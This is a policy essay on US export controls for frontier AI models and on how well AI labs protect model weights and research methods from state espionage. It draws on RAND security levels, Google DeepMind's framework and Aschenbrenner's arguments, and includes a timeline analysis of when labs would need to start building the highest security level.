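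On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department applied export law directly to AI models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could receive its new Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic responded by withdrawing both models from everyone. Commerce lifted the controls within three weeks, after BIS reassessed the risk, according to a post by Lutnick quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

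In this episode, as in Whitaker's plan, the government used BIS and treated online access to a model as something it could license. But Whitaker had proposed published rules, tests to show when a model was militarily important, and allowance for foreign talent, whereas Commerce acted through a confidential letter to one company. S&P Global (2026) reported that the head of BIS told a House committee the order had no interagency review and needed none. The order restricted who could use the models, which is different from making their weights harder to steal.

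It also showed how uncertain the law is. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the use of export law as unprecedented. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that answering a foreigner's question may not "release" a model, because the user never sees its weights or code. Commerce could reply that distillation makes access equivalent to release. The essay counters that the deemed-export rule excludes the finished programs customers run, even though engineers can, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from them. Anyone who receives a model's weights, by contrast, has the technology itself. Existing law therefore supports Whitaker's proposed controls on weights better than his controls on access.

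Rep. Liccardo's office raised concerns about American competitiveness and the future of the wider AI industry in its *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). In 2024, Whitaker had answered such concerns by proposing to confine controls to models with serious military uses. That reassures companies only if they can tell in advance which models those are.

Federal policy otherwise remains mostly voluntary. A 2026 executive order, EO 14409, keeps to voluntary measures but adds a classified government assessment of AI models, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. The order partly fits Whitaker's call for government involvement in the most sensitive tests, but it does not set the security floor he proposes.

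At a House Intelligence Committee hearing in July 2026, former officials urged the intelligence agencies to devote more resources to protecting AI companies from spies. H.R. McMaster, a national security adviser in President Trump's first term, said that counterintelligence had lagged far behind the threat, partly because resources had shifted to counterterrorism after the September 11 attacks. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) notes that the White House has told security agencies to help safeguard advanced AI, but has not created a dedicated counterintelligence framework like the one it ordered for quantum research. Whitaker's plan has a similar gap, because it gives the main job to BIS, which licenses exports and does not specialise in catching spies.

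## Whether labs can reach a level that would stop a state

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, the level meant to protect against criminals and insiders. The newspaper got the grades from two unnamed people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). The newspaper also quoted Brianna Rosen, who once worked for the White House National Security Council and has examined both labs' security. She said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", well below the level needed to protect against China. Reuters could not independently verify the report.

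Anthropic replied that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. That is a reasonable objection to the exact grade, because outsiders see little of the controls that separate SL3 from SL2, such as how many people can reach the weights and through what software. The objection matters less for states, because Anthropic's own August risk report had put sophisticated insiders, and state attackers who exploit previously unknown software flaws, "out of scope" for its current safeguards. The company added that no frontier developer meets that standard and that it was investing heavily to reach it. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Reuters. It had told the Financial Times in November that it protects its technology "as a matter of national importance", according to Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*.

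That November article described what the labs were doing about spies. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and closes off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies to watch for risks among its staff, and it warned investors that people apply for its jobs under false identities. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that even senior vice-presidents need prior approval to visit. These measures protect conversations and documents at least as much as weights, so they suit Whitaker's priorities. But they may not raise a lab's security level on RAND's scale, because the levels are cumulative. A lab with excellent vetting but loose control over copies of its weights would still fall short of SL3.

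### What Google DeepMind disclosed in 2024

Whitaker puts Google DeepMind's grade below SL3 in City Journal and below SL2 in the Center for AI Policy interview. These cannot both be accurate reports of what the company wrote, and the first is closer. The original version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, lists five levels of protection for weights, numbered 0 to 4. Level 0, "status quo", consists of industry-standard controls such as multifactor authentication and basic limits on access. Google gave level 0 no RAND equivalent and described level 1 as approximately RAND's SL3. A company at level 0 was therefore below SL3, but nothing in the document places it below SL2.

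Google's "self-assessment" is one row of a table rather than a published audit, and readers inferred that "status quo" described Google itself. One of them was Aschenbrenner, who writes in Situational Awareness, his June 2024 essay series, that Google DeepMind admits to being at level 0. He explains Google's scale by the attackers each level would stop. Stopping cybercriminals would take about level 1.5, stopping "the North Koreas of the world" would take level 3, and having any chance against a priority effort by the most capable states would take level 4. In Google's table, levels 3 and 4 correspond roughly to RAND's SL4 and SL5. Aschenbrenner's description of those levels is almost exactly the shorthand that Whitaker attributes to RAND, in a paragraph that also mentions Aschenbrenner's essay, so the country names may well have come from Aschenbrenner.

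### What the labs promise now

In METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the research group METR counted eleven developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, whose safety policies cover the security of model weights. Google pegs its policy to RAND's scale, which makes its ambitions easy to compare with Whitaker's. In Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, the company recommends a minimum level for each dangerous capability:

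| What the model can do | Recommended level |
|---|---|
| Help people with low to medium resources cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | SL2+ |
| Add severe harm by assisting high-impact cyberattacks | SL2+ |
| Systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings | SL2+ |
| Substantially accelerate AI progress | SL3 |
| Replace any Google team that works on AI capabilities, at similar cost | SL4 |

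SL2+ is Google's own grade, which adds measures to SL2 against insiders and well-funded attackers who do not work for a state. The list does not assign SL5 to any capability, although Google had described a roughly equivalent level in 2024.

Google concedes that a state might want a model that excels at cyberattacks, but argues that automated defences would limit the damage from a theft and that stronger security would slow innovation too much. For models that accelerate research, it expects the acceleration to come from whole systems of models and workflows, which would make the weights alone less useful to a thief. Whitaker similarly holds that weights matter less than methods, but he concluded that labs should guard their methods more closely, while Google uses the point to justify a lower security level for the weights.

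The levels are recommendations, and Google may accept weaker security if that matches how other companies protect similar models, or if it judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. It adopts RAND's goals for each level but does not commit to RAND's list of measures. A staff member at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, welcomes the move from SL2 to SL2+ in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, but criticises the company for relying on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

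Google grades its own security, and RAND graded Anthropic's from outside, if Anthropic's account is right. Whitaker wants rules that would make a company's export licences depend partly on its security. Neither method would be enough for that, and BIS would need inspectors with access to the companies.

### Whether anyone can stop a top-priority operation

RAND judged SL5 out of reach in 2024 but also described the safeguards a developer would have to build. On this view, the obstacle is unfinished engineering, which years of research and public help could overcome. The SL5 Task Force, which works on how labs could reach the level, takes the same position. Google's 2024 framework illustrates the engineering involved. At its highest level, people generally cannot access the weights even with a colleague's approval, and the most valuable models run on dedicated hardware that protects them during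 use. The public help would include information as well as money. Rosen wants the government to give labs classified threat assessments and specialist expertise, according to Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*.

Aschenbrenner thinks only a government project would be secure enough. In Situational Awareness, he cites a security expert who estimated that even after an all-out private crash programme to improve security, China could probably still steal the weights of an AGI system if it made the theft its first priority. Getting the probability below 10% would require, "more or less, a government project". He argues that only the state can vet employees intensively, threaten them with prison for leaking secrets, guard data centres like military bases and draw on what the NSA knows about foreign attackers.

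The estimate comes from one unnamed person, and Aschenbrenner does not give the reasoning behind it. His list of successful state operations also shows that government security can fail. It includes the theft of 22 million security-clearance files from the US government and the infiltration of an atomic weapons programme whose computers had no outside connection. The state could use the powers he names without owning or running a lab. Private contractors already build nuclear submarines with cleared staff under government security rules, and the second step of Whitaker's ladder follows that model. Aschenbrenner makes a good case that the government has to help secure the labs, but a much weaker one that it has to take over their research.

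Some of RAND's experts were more pessimistic than either camp and thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. If they are right, a lab should aim to make theft slower and more expensive. Judging roughly from RAND's attacker classes, a defence that defeats OC4 operations forces a state to mount an OC5 operation instead, at up to a hundred times the cost (as much as $1 billion). Aschenbrenner partly accepts this reasoning. He writes that American security "only" has to stay ahead of the intensity of Chinese espionage, which he thought had not yet reached its most extreme form.

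Making theft more expensive is a sensible aim for ordinary commercial models, because they lose value as better ones appear. A thief who needs two years to get the weights ends up with a two-year-old model. This aim is less reassuring for a model that could automate AI research, since a government that believed the model could do so would consider a billion dollars a low price for it.

Whitaker hopes that labs can eventually do more than delay a state. In the Center for AI Policy interview, he said that security for AGI should eventually be "completely impermeable" to state espionage. But he also said that the United States could use advanced AI to find back doors in foreign data centres and disable them. If so, a rival may be able to use its own AI against American data centres in the same way, and no lab could honestly certify that its defences were impermeable.

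It would be more practical to define SL5 by odds. Suppose it means that a top-priority effort by a leading state has an 80 to 90 percent chance of failing over two years. This definition survives the objection that nothing is state-proof, because it allows for some successful thefts. It also shows how the risk builds up. If the odds stay constant and each two-year period is independent of the last, the chance of getting through six years without a theft is:

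0.8³ ≈ 0.51 at the lower figure, and 0.9³ ≈ 0.73 at the higher

The chance of at least one theft in six years is therefore between 27 and 49 percent. The better defence still leaves a 10 percent risk in its first two years, slightly more than the single digits Aschenbrenner wants. The odds would also be hard to check, because top-priority operations are rare and secret. Anyone who claimed 90 percent would be relying on expert judgement, much as RAND did when it scored the attacks.

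### The price of moving first

Rosen told the Financial Times that better security would require labs to isolate systems from outside networks, tighten control over suppliers and let fewer employees see sensitive information. Mehta reports that these measures could slow model development. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner gives a longer list of measures, under which researchers would work in rooms built for classified material, several people would have to approve any code before it ran, and labs would need new kinds of hardware encryption.

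Aschenbrenner would also isolate the data centres that run finished models, which he expects to be much larger than those used for training. RAND exempts copies in production use from isolation. The difference matters commercially because a lab cannot serve millions of customers over the internet from isolated machines. RAND's version would let the lab keep selling access, but it would give thieves reason to concentrate on the production copies. Aschenbrenner's version might force the lab to reserve its strongest models for internal work or for a few approved customers.

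Like the Institute for Progress, Aschenbrenner thinks a lab has little commercial reason to accept these burdens alone. He calls this a tragedy of the commons and gives the example of security that slows research by 10 percent. Simple arithmetic supports his point. If one lab slowed down by 10 percent and its American rival did not, a two-month lead over that rival would disappear in 20 months (2 ÷ 0.1). If every American lab slowed down by 10 percent, their average lead of about seven months over Chinese models would last 70 months, provided that Chinese labs kept up their present pace.

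The result depends heavily on the 10 percent figure, which is illustrative rather than measured. At 30 percent, the national lead would last only about 23 months. Aschenbrenner also exaggerates the alternative when he compares keeping 90 percent of the speed with keeping no advantage at all. Few thefts would give a rival everything at once.

Still, people with different interests agree that labs have to act together. Google DeepMind writes that its recommended levels will work only if the entire field applies them, and stresses this most for SL4. Mehta reports that Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the labs could do much more and "should frankly be required to". This supports Whitaker's preference for a federal rule. Under a voluntary policy like Google's, each company can cite the others' weak security as a reason not to improve its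 own.

### Testing the ladder against lead times

Whitaker meant the first security level he proposed, SP 800-171 (SL3 on RAND's scale), for the generation of models after those of 2024. If the Financial Times is right, the two leading labs had only roughly reached that level by December 2026.

By then they had arguably also met his condition for the next step, that AI systems become key targets for state espionage. On December 2 the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems, according to Faisal. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) reports that American officials said the threat was neither immediate nor widespread. Even so, a foreign intelligence service would want those discoveries and could use them without obtaining the weights.

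The ladder's main difficulty is how long the higher levels take to build. Aschenbrenner writes in Situational Awareness that secure infrastructure for weights probably takes many years, because it needs new hardware, a different data centre design and repeated testing. If SL5 takes five years, and the first model to need it arrives in December 2027, close to the date Aschenbrenner had in mind for AGI, work had to start by December 2022. If that model arrives in December 2030, work had to start by December 2025.

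A lab that follows the ladder literally starts work when tests show that such a model is near. Google DeepMind planned such tests in 2024. It wanted a warning before a model came within a sixfold increase in "effective compute" of a dangerous threshold, a measure that combines computing power with better methods. Aschenbrenner estimated that better methods add half an order of magnitude a year, and he thought extra computing power was about as important. Together they would give a tenfold increase each year, and a sixfold increase would take:

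log₁₀ 6 ≈ 0.78 years, or a little over nine months

| Work on SL5 begins | SL5 is ready | If the model arrives in December 2027 | If the model arrives in December 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024, when the *Playbook* appeared | July 2029 | 19 months late | 17 months early |
| December 2026, after the reviews | December 2031 | 4 years late | 1 year late |
| Nine months before the model arrives | 4 years 3 months after the model | 4 years 3 months late | 4 years 3 months late |

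Slower AI progress helps a lab that has already started securing itself, but not one that waits for the warning, because if the model arrives later, that lab also starts later. It then has to hold the model back for years or run it with inadequate protection. In 2024 Google said that in such a case it would put development or deployment on hold, or add other protocols to keep the model below the threshold. It would be very hard for a lab to keep a model on hold for four years if its competitors did not do the same.

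Even if reaching SL5 took three years instead of the assumed five, the lab that waited would still be 27 months late. AI tools might speed up the software work, but probably not building data centres or vetting staff, and attackers would have similar tools.

Whitaker favored a gradual approach because he thought the strictest requirements would be neither feasible nor desirable at the outset. He was right about feasibility. If no lab could reach SL5 in 2024, a legal duty to do so would have amounted to a ban on training frontier models. It was also reasonable at the time to consider strict rules undesirable, because they would have slowed researchers to protect weights that even Aschenbrenner considered of minor value. If progress had then stalled, the labs would have spent the money for nothing. Aschenbrenner also wants labs to tighten security in stages, because he expects a sudden crackdown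 on unprepared labs to be far more painful.

The two men differ mainly over when the work should start. Whitaker could keep his ladder for the rules that labs must obey and drop it for the preparations. The government could pay for secure hardware and require new data centres to allow for isolation years before any model had to run at SL5. Labs could then postpone the measures that burden researchers most, such as secure rooms and limits on travel, until tests showed they were needed. Parts of his programme already fit this approach. He proposed federal research money for cybersecurity, and his energy bargain would reach companies while they were still choosing sites and designs. But like the ladder itself, this split would protect weights better than methods, because it postpones the restrictions on people that matter most for protecting methods.
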